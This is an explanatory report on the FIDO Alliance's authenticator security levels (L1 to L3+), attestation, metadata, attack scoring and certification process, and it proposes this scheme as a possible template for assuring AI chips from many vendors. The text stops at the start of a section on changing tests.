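# FIDO authenticator certification levels and metadata as a model for assuring AI chips from many vendors

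## Authenticators, attestation and why websites need outside assurance

The FIDO (Fast IDentity Online) Alliance is an industry association that develops standards for logging in without passwords and certifies products that follow them. The login devices come from many competing vendors, and some protect the secrets inside them much better than others. FIDO therefore grades the devices for security and publishes a signed file where websites can look up a particular model's grade. People who need to check what AI chips from several manufacturers are running have a similar problem, and FIDO's arrangement is a possible template for them.

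### What an authenticator does

An authenticator is a device or program that holds a user's private login keys and signs challenges from websites. It may be a USB security key, a protected component inside a phone or laptop, or ordinary software. The website, employer or other service that accepts the login is called the relying party. Two specifications, together known as FIDO2, govern the exchange between them (W3C and FIDO Alliance, 2019). WebAuthn, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines how a website communicates with the browser, and FIDO's Client-to-Authenticator Protocol covers the link between the browser and the authenticator.

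All of this relies on digital signatures, which use a pair of mathematically linked keys. Whoever holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot feasibly produce one. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. A website that stores public keys instead of passwords loses little if its database leaks.

The current version of the standard, W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), describes registration roughly as follows. The website's server generates a random number called the challenge and sends it to the browser. The challenge should be at least 16 bytes long. The browser passes the request to the authenticator together with the website's domain. The user approves with a touch, a PIN or a fingerprint. The authenticator then creates a new key pair for that one website, keeps the private key and returns the public key,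 which the server stores with the user's account.

At login the server sends a new challenge. The authenticator finds the private key it made for this website and computes

signature = Sign(private key, authenticator data ‖ SHA-256(client data))

where ‖ means joining two strings end to end and SHA-256 is a standard function that condenses data into a short fingerprint. The client data, which the browser assembles, contains the challenge and the origin, meaning the address of the page that made the request. The authenticator data contains a fingerprint of the website's domain and a few flags, such as whether the user was present and whether a PIN or fingerprint check succeeded. The server verifies the signature with the stored public key, then confirms that the challenge is the one it issued and that the origin is its own. An attacker who records the signature gains nothing, since the next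 login will use a different challenge.

The origin and the domain make the scheme resistant to phishing, in which a fake website imitates a real one and collects whatever the victim types. Suppose a customer of example.com follows a bad link to examp1e.com, with a digit in place of the letter. The customer may not notice, but the browser gives the authenticator the website's actual domain, and the authenticator ignores every key it made for a different domain. It has no key for examp1e.com, so it cannot sign, even if the attacker is relaying a live challenge from the real website. If a faulty authenticator signed anyway, the signed message would contain the wrong origin and the real server would reject it. W3C requires the server to check the origin partly for that case.

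The protection has limits. A website that still accepts passwords alongside passkeys leaves those passwords for attackers to steal, which is why the FIDO Alliance's *Passkeys The Journey to Prevent Phishing Pt2* (2025) treats a passkey-only strategy as fundamental to preventing phishing. Malicious code running on the website's own domain can also defeat the protection, because the browser sees the correct address. Registration is weaker than login, because an attacker who can tamper with it may be able to substitute their own key.

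"Passkey" is the everyday name for a login credential of this kind. W3C defines it more narrowly, as a credential that the authenticator can find from the website's domain alone, so the user need not type a username first. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Attestation* (2024) uses the word for any key that authenticates a user, which is the more common usage. Some passkeys never leave the device that created them, while synced passkeys are copied between a user's devices, typically through a cloud account. To judge how well a synced passkey is protected, a website has to consider every place it might be copied to, as well as the syncing service.

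### What attestation proves

A successful login shows that whoever registered the key has come back, but not where the key is stored. A bank might reasonably care whether it is dealing with a hardened security key or a short script on an infected laptop, but both return public keys of exactly the same form.

FIDO's answer is attestation, which in general means a signed statement by a device about what it is. A FIDO authenticator can produce one at registration. It uses a separate private key, the attestation key, to sign the new public key, an identifier for its model and the fingerprint of the client data. The attestation key is unrelated to the user, and in a USB security key the vendor has usually installed it during manufacture. The FIDO Alliance white paper compares the process to an immigration official checking a passport for the proper seals.

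The website still has to establish that the attestation key belongs to the vendor, which it does with a certificate chain. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain holder. The vendor's root key signs a certificate for an issuing key, and the issuing key signs a certificate for the attestation key. The website checks each signature until it reaches a root certificate it already trusts. W3C recommends these three tiers, with a separate issuing authority for each authenticator model, so that a problem with one model is easier to isolate. The signature checks don't help if the website trusts the wrong root. The standard leaves the choice of acceptable roots to the website and mentions FIDO's metadata service as one place to get them.

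The model identifier is the AAGUID, a 128-bit number that the vendor assigns to all substantially identical authenticators. Without a signature, it is weak evidence of the model, since any program can send any number. The FIDO Alliance paper calls an AAGUID without attestation only "informational". A website might use it to show the right icon, but should not base a security decision on it.

Several design choices limit what attestation can reveal:

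- Attestation is optional. The website may not request it, and the user or the device may decline to provide it. As of May 2024, synced passkeys provided none.
- Some authenticators only perform self-attestation, in which the new login key signs the statement about itself. This protects the statement against alteration and provides no evidence of who made the device.
- Authenticators built into laptops and phones often have no attestation key ready for FIDO when they ship. An online attestation service creates one later, and the website has to trust that service as it would trust a manufacturer.
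- Many devices share one attestation key. In the same 2024 paper, FIDO puts its requirement at more than 100,000 devices per key, so that websites cannot use the key to follow a person around the web.

Sharing a key across a batch weakens security, because an attacker who extracts the key from one device can write software that passes for any device in the batch. Employers have an exception called enterprise attestation, in which the statement includes a serial number or similar identifier. If the vendor builds this into a device, it must supply the device directly to the organization that ordered it, and the device reveals the identifier only to websites on a list fixed in advance.

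When every check passes, the website has good evidence that the new login key came from a particular model of authenticator, but no evidence that the model is secure. A vendor could install a sound attestation key in a device with a poor random number generator. An attacker might then guess the login keys, and every attestation from the device would still verify. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2017) has a status code for models with weaknesses that expose registered keys, and one of its examples is weak randomness that leads to predictable keys. Websites therefore need some other basis for deciding whether to trust a model.

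### Why a website needs someone else's grade

A website cannot easily close this gap alone because the system is open. W3C says one benefit of WebAuthn is that relying parties do not have to supply hardware, since each user can obtain any conforming authenticator and use it with any number of websites. A large website may therefore encounter hundreds of models from vendors whose designs, source code and factories it has no right to inspect. A big bank could perhaps pay a laboratory to take the popular models apart, and pay again when the firmware changes, but other banks would be paying for the same work. Most relying parties could not afford such testing and would have to rely on the vendors' marketing.

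It would help websites to have a common grade, awarded on the same terms to every vendor, and an automatic way to look up a model's grade from the AAGUID in its attestation while the user is waiting to register. FIDO provides the grade through its certification levels and the lookup through its metadata. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025) gives essentially this rationale for the metadata: FIDO supports a wide variety of devices in a competitive market, so relying parties need some means of discovering and verifying their characteristics. The FIDO Alliance's *Security Certification* page presents the levels as a way for organizations to compare security properties when choosing products. Vendors also get independent support for claims that buyers would otherwise discount.

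It is harder to establish how much websites were asking for this. In the FIDO Alliance's *First 10 Products Awarded New FIDO Authenticator Security Certification* (2018), Brett McDowell, then its executive director, described a market need for "a more transparent view into the security of FIDO Certified authenticators". He also argued that better information about devices would let services interrupt users less often with extra checks. Both points are plausible, but they come from a press release for the program. The release names Google, Facebook and Bank of America among companies benefiting from FIDO authentication, but a company can benefit from it without using the certification grades.

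Many relying parties can do without attestation and outside assurance. A discussion forum that replaces passwords with passkeys gets the phishing resistance whatever device its members use, and rejecting some devices would mostly annoy people. The case for these checks is strongest where one compromised account can do serious damage. The FIDO Alliance advises employers with high security needs to always request attestation, and warns that without it a relying party may find it difficult to decide whether to allow a credential.

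### How the program developed

FIDO formed in July 2012, when the stronger alternatives to passwords did not work with one another. Its metadata came well before its certification levels. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO UAF Authenticator Metadata Service v1.0* (2014) is dated 8 December 2014, one day before the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO 1.0 Specifications Are Published and Final* (2014) announced the first final specifications. FIDO had two protocols at that stage, the Universal Authentication Framework (UAF) and Universal 2nd Factor (U2F), which added a device as a second login step. The metadata at first covered only UAF, and a later white paper, the FIDO Alliance's *The FIDO UAF Metadata Service*, still described the U2F version as work in progress.

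Early FIDO certification tested whether a product followed the specifications and worked with other products. Security grading came later. The FIDO Alliance specification of February 2017 reserved status codes for four security levels, and the revision history in the FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Certification Program Policy* (2018) dates the first approved version to April 2017. The program launched publicly on 20 March 2018 with two levels, L1 and L2. The FIDO Alliance announcement lists six organizations with products certified at L1, one company (Feitian Technologies) at L2, and six laboratories accredited to evaluate L2 devices. Later in 2018 the FIDO Alliance added L3 and L3+, which address increasingly determined attacks on both software and hardware.

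WebAuthn became a web standard in March 2019. W3C published its third edition on 25 August 2026 under the title "Level 3", which is unrelated to FIDO's L3 grade. FIDO's current metadata statement specification dates from May 2025. FIDO now offers five grades, including L1+ for hardened software, and every certified authenticator must reach at least L1.

### The same question for AI chips

The data center processors that train and run AI models can also produce attestations. Their signed statements describe the firmware and configuration a chip is running as well as the chip's model. The verifier who checks a statement might be a cloud customer worried about confidential data, an auditor, or a government agency enforcing a rule on AI computing. Like the bank with its security keys, the verifier receives statements from several vendors' hardware, signed with keys that each vendor installed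 by its own methods, in chips that the verifier cannot open. A valid signature shows that the statement came from a key the vendor vouches for, but not how hard it would be to extract that key or to run altered firmware behind a report that looks normal. The chip's owner may be the person best placed to try, with physical access to the hardware and sometimes a motive. The verifier therefore still has to decide how far to trust each vendor's statements. It is an open question whether independent grades and a public record of them could support that decision, and how much of FIDO's design would work for AI chips.

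## What each certification level requires

FIDO defines its levels mainly by the attacker an authenticator should withstand. At L1 that is an ordinary app on the user's device, or a criminal working from a distance. At L3+ it is a specialist with a laboratory who has cut open the chip. The FIDO Alliance's final security requirements of March 2025 describe the levels roughly as follows:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What the authenticator needs | Example |
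|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Apps without special privileges; remote phishing and replay | Any hardware or software | Phone with a hardware key store |
| L1+ | Malware that temporarily gains control of the operating system | Software hardened against analysis and tampering | Authenticator built into a phone app |
| L2 | Malware with lasting control of the operating system | A restricted operating environment | USB security key |
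| L3 | Someone holding the device who leaves its chips closed | The same, with certified resistance to physical attack | Certified secure area of a phone's processor |
| L3+ | Someone who opens the chip and works on the silicon | The same, against advanced physical attack | Certified smartcard-grade chip |

FIDO stresses that its examples are only illustrative. A product on any of these platforms still has to meet every requirement for its level.

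The rules in force come from two sets of documents. The FIDO Alliance (2025) certification policy, version 1.4.1 of 14 October 2025, governs the process and the scoring of attacks. The security requirements are at version 1.6. In May 2026 the FIDO Alliance published a review draft of version 1.7, warning that it may change and that nobody should build products to it yet. The draft's listed changes cover details such as what a factory reset must erase, and none alters what a level means. The draft therefore helps to explain the levels, though its wording is not yet binding.

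### L1: any device

Almost any design can reach L1. The authenticator must keep its secrets from ordinary apps on the same device and prevent anyone from simply copying its data to another device. At this level FIDO assumes the operating system is genuine, so an L1 certificate offers no assurance if malware takes over the system. The policy's one example of a product that would fail is one that makes its keys readily available to other applications or users.

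A phone with a hardware key store is a typical L1 device, even though the key store is a protected component. FIDO counts all the hardware and software that generates keys, checks the user or produces signatures as part of the authenticator. In the May 2026 draft, only an authenticator that runs entirely inside a restricted operating environment can qualify for L2 or above. A phone app that keeps its keys in protected hardware but runs its own code under the main operating system does not qualify. Malware in control of the phone might be unable to copy the key, but it could tamper with the code that controls when the key is used.

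Some L1 products are dedicated hardware rather than phone apps. SecuGen's Unity 20, a fingerprint key that stores passkeys and fingerprint templates on the device, was reported in October to hold an L1 certificate (Jadhav, 2026, *SecuGen Unity 20 fingerprint key gains FIDO2 certification*). BIO-key, another biometrics company, had obtained L1 a month earlier (Jadhav, 2026, *BIO-key earns FIDO2 Level 1 authenticator certification*). An L1 certificate doesn't show whether a hardware vendor stopped at that level because it involves no laboratory and so costs less, or because the device would fail at L2.

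### L1+: hardened software

L1+ is for software-only authenticators that must stay secure on a device the attacker partly controls. FIDO assumes the attacker may use malware that temporarily gains high privileges, including through some root exploits, which use flaws to take complete control of the operating system. The software cannot rely on the hardware for protection, so it has to protect itself.

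The best-known technique is white-box cryptography, which blends a secret key into the program's calculations so that the key is hard to extract even for someone who can watch every step. Vendors usually add obfuscation, which makes code hard to read, and checks that detect debuggers, emulators or altered code. FIDO does not require any of these techniques but considers a program unlikely to reach the level without them.

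Such defenses are hard to judge from a design document, so the vendor must hire a FIDO-accredited testing laboratory to attack the product. The vendor gives the laboratory the compiled iOS or Android program or, if the product is a software kit for other developers, a demonstration app and an integration guide. The testers try to reverse-engineer the code, inject false data through its interfaces, and extract secrets from storage or from memory while the program runs. If the product uses white-box cryptography, they also look for statistical traces of the key in intermediate values and introduce errors to see whether the faulty results reveal it.

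The May 2026 draft limits the L1+ test to 40 person-days within ten calendar weeks. Its list of changes from version 1.6 does not include this test, so the same limits presumably apply today. Forty person-days is a serious effort for a commercial test, but a criminal group that expects to profit from a popular banking app could spend much longer.

### L2: a restricted operating environment

At L2, the authenticator should stay secure even when malware has permanent control of the main operating system, including its kernel. It must run in a restricted operating environment, a protected area separate from the main operating system, because hardened software is no longer enough. It must also support attestation.

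The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Allowed Restricted Operating Environments List* (draft, May 2026) explains what that separation involves. The environment must protect itself from modification even while the device is switched off. This requires secure boot, in which the device checks at startup that its firmware is an authorized version. Nothing outside the environment may change its memory, registers or storage, and only protocol messages may pass in or out. Any other apps in the environment must be strongly isolated from the authenticator. FIDO also recommends keeping the environment small and devoted to security, without large graphics engines or web browsers, and having security experts review its code.

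The version in force, the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Allowed Restricted Operating Environments List* (2025), accepts the following technologies, among others:

- Trusted execution environments (TEEs), which are isolated areas of a processor. The list covers those based on Arm's TrustZone, several Intel technologies and AMD's security coprocessor.
- Windows 10 virtualization-based security, in which a hypervisor, a layer of software beneath the operating system, walls off a small part of the machine.
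- Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs), the security components found in most PCs.
- Secure elements, which are tamper-resistant microcontrollers of the kind used in bank cards.
- Ordinary embedded processors with all their memory in the same package, if they have secure boot, no way to install applications and no networking software.

A vendor whose design fits none of the entries can describe it in detail to the Security Secretariat, the FIDO staff who review evaluations. The Secretariat then decides whether the design qualifies.

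The technologies on this list differ widely in how much protection they give. A secure element resists physical tampering, but the embedded processor is explicitly not required to. FIDO also approves most of these technologies as a class. For example, it accepts every operating system that runs on TrustZone hardware, whoever wrote it, for any authenticator that uses one. A carelessly written operating system could undo much of the hardware's isolation and still be on the list. An L2 certificate is therefore good evidence that the design separates the authenticator from the main operating system, but weaker evidence of how well a particular product does so.

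L2 also leaves some attacks possible. The restricted environment may share a processor, memory and cache with the main operating system, and FIDO does not claim that an L2 authenticator can resist an attack through the hypervisor. According to the May 2026 draft, authenticators at L1, L1+ and L2 do not have to limit their login keys to signing valid FIDO messages. Software outside the authenticator may assemble the data for signing, which gives a compromised operating system more ways to misuse a key it cannot copy.

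A further level, L2+, would deal with hypervisor attacks by giving the restricted environment its own resources. It appears throughout FIDO's documents, but no vendor can obtain it. The policy describes its target as "substantial attacks", a term FIDO's working group has yet to define. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Authenticator Security Requirements* (2017) numbered the levels from L1 to L5 and had no requirements for the middle one, which seems to have become L2+ when FIDO renamed the levels in 2018. Some individual requirements are labelled "L2+ and higher", including the one that limits keys to valid FIDO messages, but in practice they start at L3.

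### L3 and L3+: resisting someone who has the device

At L3 the attacker has the authenticator in hand. They can attach probes to the connections between chips, measure electrical and radio emissions that vary with the secret key, or disturb the device, for example with a voltage spike, so that it makes a revealing mistake. FIDO gives the example of a skilled amateur with standard electronics equipment, who should not be able to break the device by working on the circuit board for hours or days without opening the chip packages.

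The FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3* page gives three examples of designs that would meet the level. The first is a USB key with a certified operating system on a basic processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The second runs in a certified TEE on a phone chip whose memory sits directly on top of the processor. In the third, the processor encrypts its memory and checks it for changes, inside a case that cannot be opened without leaving visible signs. The last two designs protect memory because data on an ordinary circuit board travels between processor and memory over exposed wires, where an attacker can read or alter it.

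At L3+, the attacker opens the chip's package and works directly on the silicon. FIDO's example of such an attacker is a trained professional. The FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3+* page says this person should not succeed within weeks to months using high-grade laboratory equipment. It gives an authenticator on a certified secure element or TPM as an example of a suitable design. L2's list of technologies includes both without requiring them to be certified, so L3+ requires evidence about the particular chip as well as a suitable technology.

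Few products are certified at L3+. Biometric Update's *Infineon gains FIDO Level 3+ certification on Secora ID V2 platform* reported in December 2025 that the German chipmaker Infineon had joined a small list of vendors at that level. *Infineon launches FIDO Level 3+ security key for passwordless login* (Liang, July 2026) covered a related product for USB and contactless use. Infineon's product brief, *SECORA™ ID Key S USB*, describes a security controller and a USB controller in a single package 4 millimeters square. Infineon states there that the FIDO Alliance has certified the product at L3+, but another part of the brief lists L3+ as a target.

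### Companion programs

Testing a chip's physical defenses from scratch is slow and expensive, and other schemes already do it for bank cards and passports. So for L3 and L3+, FIDO relies on outside certifications, which it calls companion programs. Vendors cannot apply without one, because FIDO says the effort would be very high and it has no established process for such applications.

FIDO draws on two outside schemes. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and many governments recognize its certificates. GlobalPlatform is an industry association that sets standards for secure chips and TEEs. Both use protection profiles, which are standard sets of security requirements for a type of product, such as a smartcard chip. A vendor then writes a security target, which applies those requirements to its own product, and a laboratory evaluates the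 product against it. FIDO accepts five profiles:

| Profile | What it covers | Counts at |
|---|---|---|
| Security IC Platform (Common Criteria) | Security chips | L3, L3+ |
| Java Card (Common Criteria) | Smartcard platforms that run small applications | L3, L3+ |
| 3S in SoC (Common Criteria) | A secure subsystem inside a larger chip | L3, L3+ |
| TEE Protection Profile (GlobalPlatform) | Trusted execution environments | L3 only |
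| FIDO2 SE (GlobalPlatform) | FIDO authenticators on secure elements | L3, L3+, by exception |

FIDO also sets a minimum for how demanding the outside evaluation must be. Common Criteria grades the search for weaknesses on a scale called AVA_VAN, where a higher number means the product withstood a stronger attacker. FIDO requires AVA_VAN.3 or an equivalent at L3, and AVA_VAN.4 or higher at L3+.

The general-purpose profiles cover little about logging in to websites, so certifying a chip against one of them does not certify it as an authenticator. A mapping table shows which parts of a protection profile correspond to each FIDO requirement. The vendor adds its evidence to the table and gives it to the accredited laboratory. For instance, FIDO requires vendors to document every cryptographic function in the authenticator. All three Common Criteria profiles contain matching requirements, so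 a vendor using a certified chip can draw on much of the existing evidence.

Where the table reads "NOT COVERED", the profile has no equivalent to the FIDO requirement. The authenticator's own software must then meet the requirement, the vendor must add it to the security target, and the laboratory must verify it during the FIDO evaluation. For example, a new rule in the May 2026 draft requires a factory reset to erase the PIN, fingerprint data and all login credentials, and no companion profile in the draft covers this. Coverage sometimes depends on the profile. FIDO asks whether a device serves as a first or second login factor, which the Java Card and TEE profiles can accommodate but the two profiles for chip hardware cannot. The laboratory can thus reuse the costly work on the chip while still checking the parts specific to FIDO.

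Common Criteria bodies normally evaluate and certify a protection profile before anyone relies on it, to check that its requirements are complete and consistent. In October 2025 FIDO made an exception for GlobalPlatform's *FIDO2 SE Protection Profile* (2024), which appeared as a public review draft in September 2024 and has no such certificate. The exception has no expiry date and covers products that implement version 2.1 of the Client-to-Authenticator Protocol and meet version 1.5.1 of FIDO's security requirements.

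The exception has some merit. GlobalPlatform wrote this profile specifically for FIDO authenticators, so it probably leaves fewer gaps than one for generic chips, and an accredited laboratory must still carry out penetration testing. However, no certification body has checked the profile for omissions, and any omission could affect every product evaluated under it. A relying party that sees only "L3+" would not know whether a product was certified under this exception.

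### Scoring an attack

FIDO says an L3 device should resist "enhanced-basic" attacks. The term refers to a range of attack potential scores, which measure how much time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment an attack needs. Laboratories use these scores to judge whether a product resists attack well enough. FIDO also scores newly reported flaws to determine whether the vendor has to repair the device and how soon.

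For L1 and L2, FIDO takes the scoring table from the general Common Criteria method and adds five numbers:

attack potential = time + expertise + knowledge + access + equipment

Each factor scores 0 points in the easiest case. Time ranges from 0 for an attack that takes a day or less to 19 for one that takes more than six months. Expertise ranges from 0 for a layperson to 8 for several experts in different fields, and knowledge from 0 for public information to 11 for the vendor's most closely guarded secrets. Access can add up to 10 points and equipment up to 9.

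A judgment about a single factor can move an attack into a different category. Suppose an expert (6 points) breaks an authenticator with specialized equipment (4) in up to a week (1), using only public information (0) and with easy access to the device (1). The total is 12, which falls in the Enhanced-Basic range of 10 to 13. If the work took a month instead, time would count 4 points, and the total of 15 would make the attack Moderate. With standard equipment instead of specialized, the original total would drop to 8, which is Basic.

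FIDO uses other tables at other levels. For L3+, and for L3 products that take the Common Criteria route, it uses one designed for smartcards. This table scores an attack twice and adds the results. Identification is the effort of working out the attack and making it succeed once, and exploitation is the effort of repeating it on another device. Take the same expert, who needs up to a week, specialized equipment, public information and a handful of sample devices. Identification comes to 2 + 5 + 0 + 0 + 3 = 10. The rest depends on how easy the attack is to repeat:

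- If a layperson can repeat it within an hour using standard equipment, exploitation adds only 2 points, all for equipment. The total is 12, which the smartcard table labels "No Rating".
- If every repetition takes an expert up to a week with specialized equipment, exploitation adds 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. The total is 22, which is Enhanced-Basic.

The single-column table for L1 and L2 does not separate these two cases. The difference matters to a relying party because an attack that anyone can repeat in an hour threatens every device of that model.

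L1+ has a third table, which also adds identification and exploitation and includes points for how hard the attack is to replicate. Each table has its own cut-offs:

| Category | L1 and L2 | L1+ | Smartcard table |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Rating | not used | 0–11 | 0–15 |
| Basic | 0–9 | 12–25 | 16–20 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 10–13 | not used | 21–24 |
| Moderate | 14–19 | 26–32 | 25–30 |
| High | 20–24 | above 32 | 31 and above |
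| Beyond High | 25 and above | not used | not used |

So a score of 12 can mean Enhanced-Basic, Basic or no rating. The terms also differ slightly in meaning between tables. In the L1 and L2 table, "Enhanced-Basic" describes the effort a particular attack requires, while in the smartcard table it describes the strength of attacker a device can still resist if that attack is the easiest one against it.

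L3 products that take the GlobalPlatform TEE route are scored by yet another method, and GlobalPlatform makes its evaluation methodology available only to its members. Two L3 certificates can therefore be based on scores calculated in different ways. FIDO's requirements used to include a table of sample platforms with smartcard and TEE scores side by side, in which a fast laptop with ordinary memory scored 18 by one method and 20 by the other. FIDO has since withdrawn the scores. It explains in an appendix to the May 2026 draft that ratings from different schemes "cannot be compared", and that the same kind of platform might score 15 or 30 depending on how the vendor built the authenticator.

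### Do the levels form one scale?

The names suggest a ranking, and under the policy each level includes the requirements of the one before. For hardware the ranking is broadly right, because the attackers each level must resist become steadily more capable from L1 through L2 and L3 to L3+. An attacker who can open a chip can usually also probe a circuit board, and malware that controls the kernel can do whatever an ordinary app can.

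L1+ is better understood as a separate branch for software than as a step between L1 and L2. A laboratory spends up to 40 person-days trying to break an L1+ authenticator. L2 does not require this test, and the laboratory only reviews the vendor's design documents. But an L2 authenticator has isolation that an L1+ program lacks, and it should withstand permanent control of the operating system, while L1+ covers only a temporary compromise.

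The comparison is awkward because a level combines the strength of the design with the depth of checking. The strength of the design is the attacker it should stop if the vendor built it correctly, and the depth of checking is how thoroughly anyone has checked that they did. An L2 security key might have an excellent design but contain a programming error that no document review would catch. An L1+ app might contain no such error and still fail once malware is permanently installed on the phone.

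The two are also mixed higher up the scale. In FIDO's current table of sample platforms, a smartcard or secure element is "L2 by default" and can reach L3 or L3+ if it has an existing certification. The same chip could therefore be L2 in one product and L3+ in another, even though it would be equally hard to break in both. Only the L3+ certificate would show that someone had tested it.

FIDO already has a way to describe the depth of checking separately. Its requirements classify tests from A0 to A4:

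- A0: the vendor demonstrates compliance during functional testing.
- A1: FIDO's staff check a written explanation.
- A2: a laboratory confirms that design documents support the claim.
- A3: the laboratory also inspects the implementation, for example its source code.
- A4: the laboratory also operates the device to see whether it behaves as described.

These labels apply to individual requirements and do not appear in the overall grade. FIDO could in principle publish separate grades for the design and for how it was checked.

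A single scale is still worth keeping because most relying parties have no specialists who could weigh a design grade against a testing grade, and a rule such as "L2 or higher" is easy to put into a purchasing contract or a few lines of code. A single scale also gives vendors a clear reason to seek a higher level, since buyers can easily see the result. The problem with L1+ is limited in practice because a company that buys only hardware keys will never have to compare an L1+ product with an L2 one.

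A bank that also accepts phone apps has to compare L1+ with L2. If it requires L2 or higher, it will reject an L1+ app that professionals spent weeks attacking and accept a security key whose design a laboratory has only reviewed on paper. That may well be the right choice if the bank is mainly worried about malware with lasting control of customers' phones. If it is more worried about programming errors in the authenticator, the L1+ test provides evidence that an L2 certificate does not.

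## Who evaluates a device and how the certificate is issued

FIDO staff decide whether to issue each certificate, but an outside laboratory does the evaluation for levels above L1. Suppose a small company has designed a USB security key with a fingerprint reader and wants an L2 certificate so that it can sell the key to banks. The company must follow the steps in the FIDO Alliance policy.

### From application to certificate

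The company starts with functional certification, which establishes that the key follows the specifications and works with other products. The company itself first runs FIDO's test tools on the key, a stage that the FIDO Alliance's *Functional Certification Program Policy* (2017) lists as "conformance self-validation". It then takes the key to an interoperability event or pays for an on-demand test.

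Next the company applies for security certification and signs a confidentiality agreement. The Certification Secretariat, the FIDO staff who run all the certification programs, checks that the application is complete. The company should have chosen an accredited laboratory by this time, and it signs a contract with the laboratory once FIDO approves the application.

The company then fills in the vendor questionnaire, explaining how the key meets each requirement. The laboratory reads the answers, settles any questions directly with the company and runs FIDO's test procedures. It records the results in a FIDO Evaluation Report, which goes to the company and the Security Secretariat.

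If the Security Secretariat approves the report, the company requests its certificate and pays the fee. FIDO aims to answer within 30 days of receiving the final documents, though a pending dispute can delay this. The company may resubmit a rejected request three times before FIDO counts the attempt as failed and charges again. Publishing the key's details in the Metadata Service is a separate, optional step.

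The work differs by level:

| Level | What the vendor prepares | Who evaluates it | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Questionnaire | Security Secretariat | Review of written explanations |
| L1+ | Questionnaire | Accredited laboratory | Penetration testing |
| L2 | Questionnaire | Accredited laboratory | Review of design documents |
| L3, L3+ | Mapping table and security target | Accredited laboratory | Review of outside evidence and penetration testing |

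At L1, the Security Secretariat both writes the evaluation report and decides whether the product passes. The two secretariats also share staff, so a few people may handle an L1 certificate from start to finish.

### The authenticator boundary

Under the FIDO Alliance security requirements, the vendor first defines the authenticator boundary, which encloses all the hardware and software that the certificate covers. The vendor must include everything that FIDO counts as part of the authenticator, along with the processor that runs its software. If the fingerprint reader in the example compares fingerprints on its own chip, that chip is inside the boundary, while a decorative light is probably outside it.

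The boundary determines what the laboratory examines and which later changes the company has to report. At L3 and L3+, any component inside the boundary that the outside certificate does not cover needs a FIDO evaluation.

FIDO does not allow cloud services or computer networks inside the boundary. One likely reason is that a laboratory can examine a particular chip and firmware version, but a cloud provider can change its servers after an evaluation. For synced passkeys, a certificate can therefore cover the component in a phone that uses the passkey but not the syncing service, which a relying party has to judge some other way.

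The wide boundary is a problem for an ordinary phone app because, at L1 and L1+, it includes the underlying operating environment, which means the phone's operating system. Read literally, FIDO's rules make every system update a change inside the boundary, and the policy does not exempt these updates. FIDO asks vendors to state which operating system versions the evaluation covers, but many phones will move past those versions within months. A relying party that sees only the level will not know whether the certificate still describes the software its customers are running.

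### One requirement at each level

FIDO sets the depth of checking separately for each requirement, using test assurance modes that range from A0 (the vendor gives a demonstration) to A4 (a laboratory operates the device). Under requirement 1.10, for example, an authenticator must check incoming data so that malformed input cannot corrupt its memory.

Suppose the key's firmware reserves 64 bytes for a certain field, and a programmer forgot to check the length of what arrives. An attacker could send a longer message, overwrite neighboring memory and perhaps take control of the key. The chance that an evaluator would notice depends on the level:

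- **L1:** The vendor explains in writing how the authenticator checks its inputs, and the Security Secretariat decides whether the explanation is sufficient (A1). Nobody at FIDO has to look at the code, so the mistake would probably survive.
- **L1+:** A laboratory checks the vendor's documentation (A2) and also covers this requirement in its penetration test. It has a reasonable chance of finding the mistake in the time allowed.
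- **L2:** A laboratory compares the vendor's explanation with the design documents (A2). The vendor supplies the procedure for this review as well as the documents. If the design includes a length check and the programmer left it out, the documents will look fine.
- **L3 and L3+:** The laboratory repeats some of the vendor's tests and then attacks the device. FIDO gives these procedures no A-label.

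Some requirements need less evaluation work. One A0 item is whether an L1 device serves as a first or second login factor, which the vendor demonstrates during interoperability testing. Where FIDO asks for an inspection of the implementation (A3), the laboratory can reuse a Common Criteria evaluation or one under FIPS 140-2, a US standard for cryptographic products.

### Reading the certificate

The certificate names the company, the product, the level, the laboratory and any outside certifications it depends on. It also gives the product's profile. In the consumer profile, FIDO forbids the enterprise attestation that would identify an individual device.

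Much of this also appears in the certificate number, which has the form SSSVVVV-SSSSTTTT-LL-PP-DDDDDDDDNNN:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| SSS | FIDO specification |
| VVVV | Version of that specification |
| SSSS | Version of the security requirements |
| TTTT | Version of the test procedures |
| LL | Certification level |
| PP | Companion program, or FA (FIDO Alliance) at L1, L1+ and L2 |
| DDDDDDDD | Date of issue |
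| NNN | Running count of certificates issued that day |

For example, a certificate number ending in GP-20260914002 would belong to the second certificate of 14 September 2026, for a product that used a GlobalPlatform program. GlobalPlatform's profile for trusted execution environments counts only at L3, so "GP" in an L3+ certificate number would presumably mean the product used the FIDO2 SE profile, which FIDO accepts only by exception.

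### When the product changes

A vendor cannot change anything inside the boundary and go on calling the product FIDO certified without further steps. It has to describe the changes in an impact analysis report, and the Security Secretariat puts them into one of three classes:

| Class | Typical change | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interfering | Fix to an ordinary function, faster code, new product name | Derivative certification: an addendum to the certificate |
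| Minor | Fix indirectly related to a security feature | Delta certification: a review of the changes, then an addendum |
| Major | New cryptographic algorithm, countermeasure or security architecture | Recertification: a full review and a new certificate |

A laboratory reviews minor and major changes at L1+ and above, and the Security Secretariat reviews them at L1. Several minor changes in one update can together count as a major change. Evaluators reuse earlier results as far as they can, even in a recertification.

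The classes make small updates cheap, but they could discourage some improvements. A vendor that adds a new defense against physical attack may face a full review, while a competitor that leaves its design alone pays nothing. FIDO has a good reason to review such changes, since new security code can introduce flaws.

The process also relies on vendors to report their own changes. FIDO can revoke the certificate of a vendor that fails to do so, but only if it finds out. Its staff search every month for misuse of the FIDO certification mark, but the policy does not provide for routinely buying certified products and comparing them with the versions the laboratory evaluated.

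A vendor that wants a higher certification level for a product needs a new security evaluation but can skip the functional tests. The vendor may request a lower level if the product no longer meets the original one. FIDO never moves a product between levels automatically.

### When the tests change

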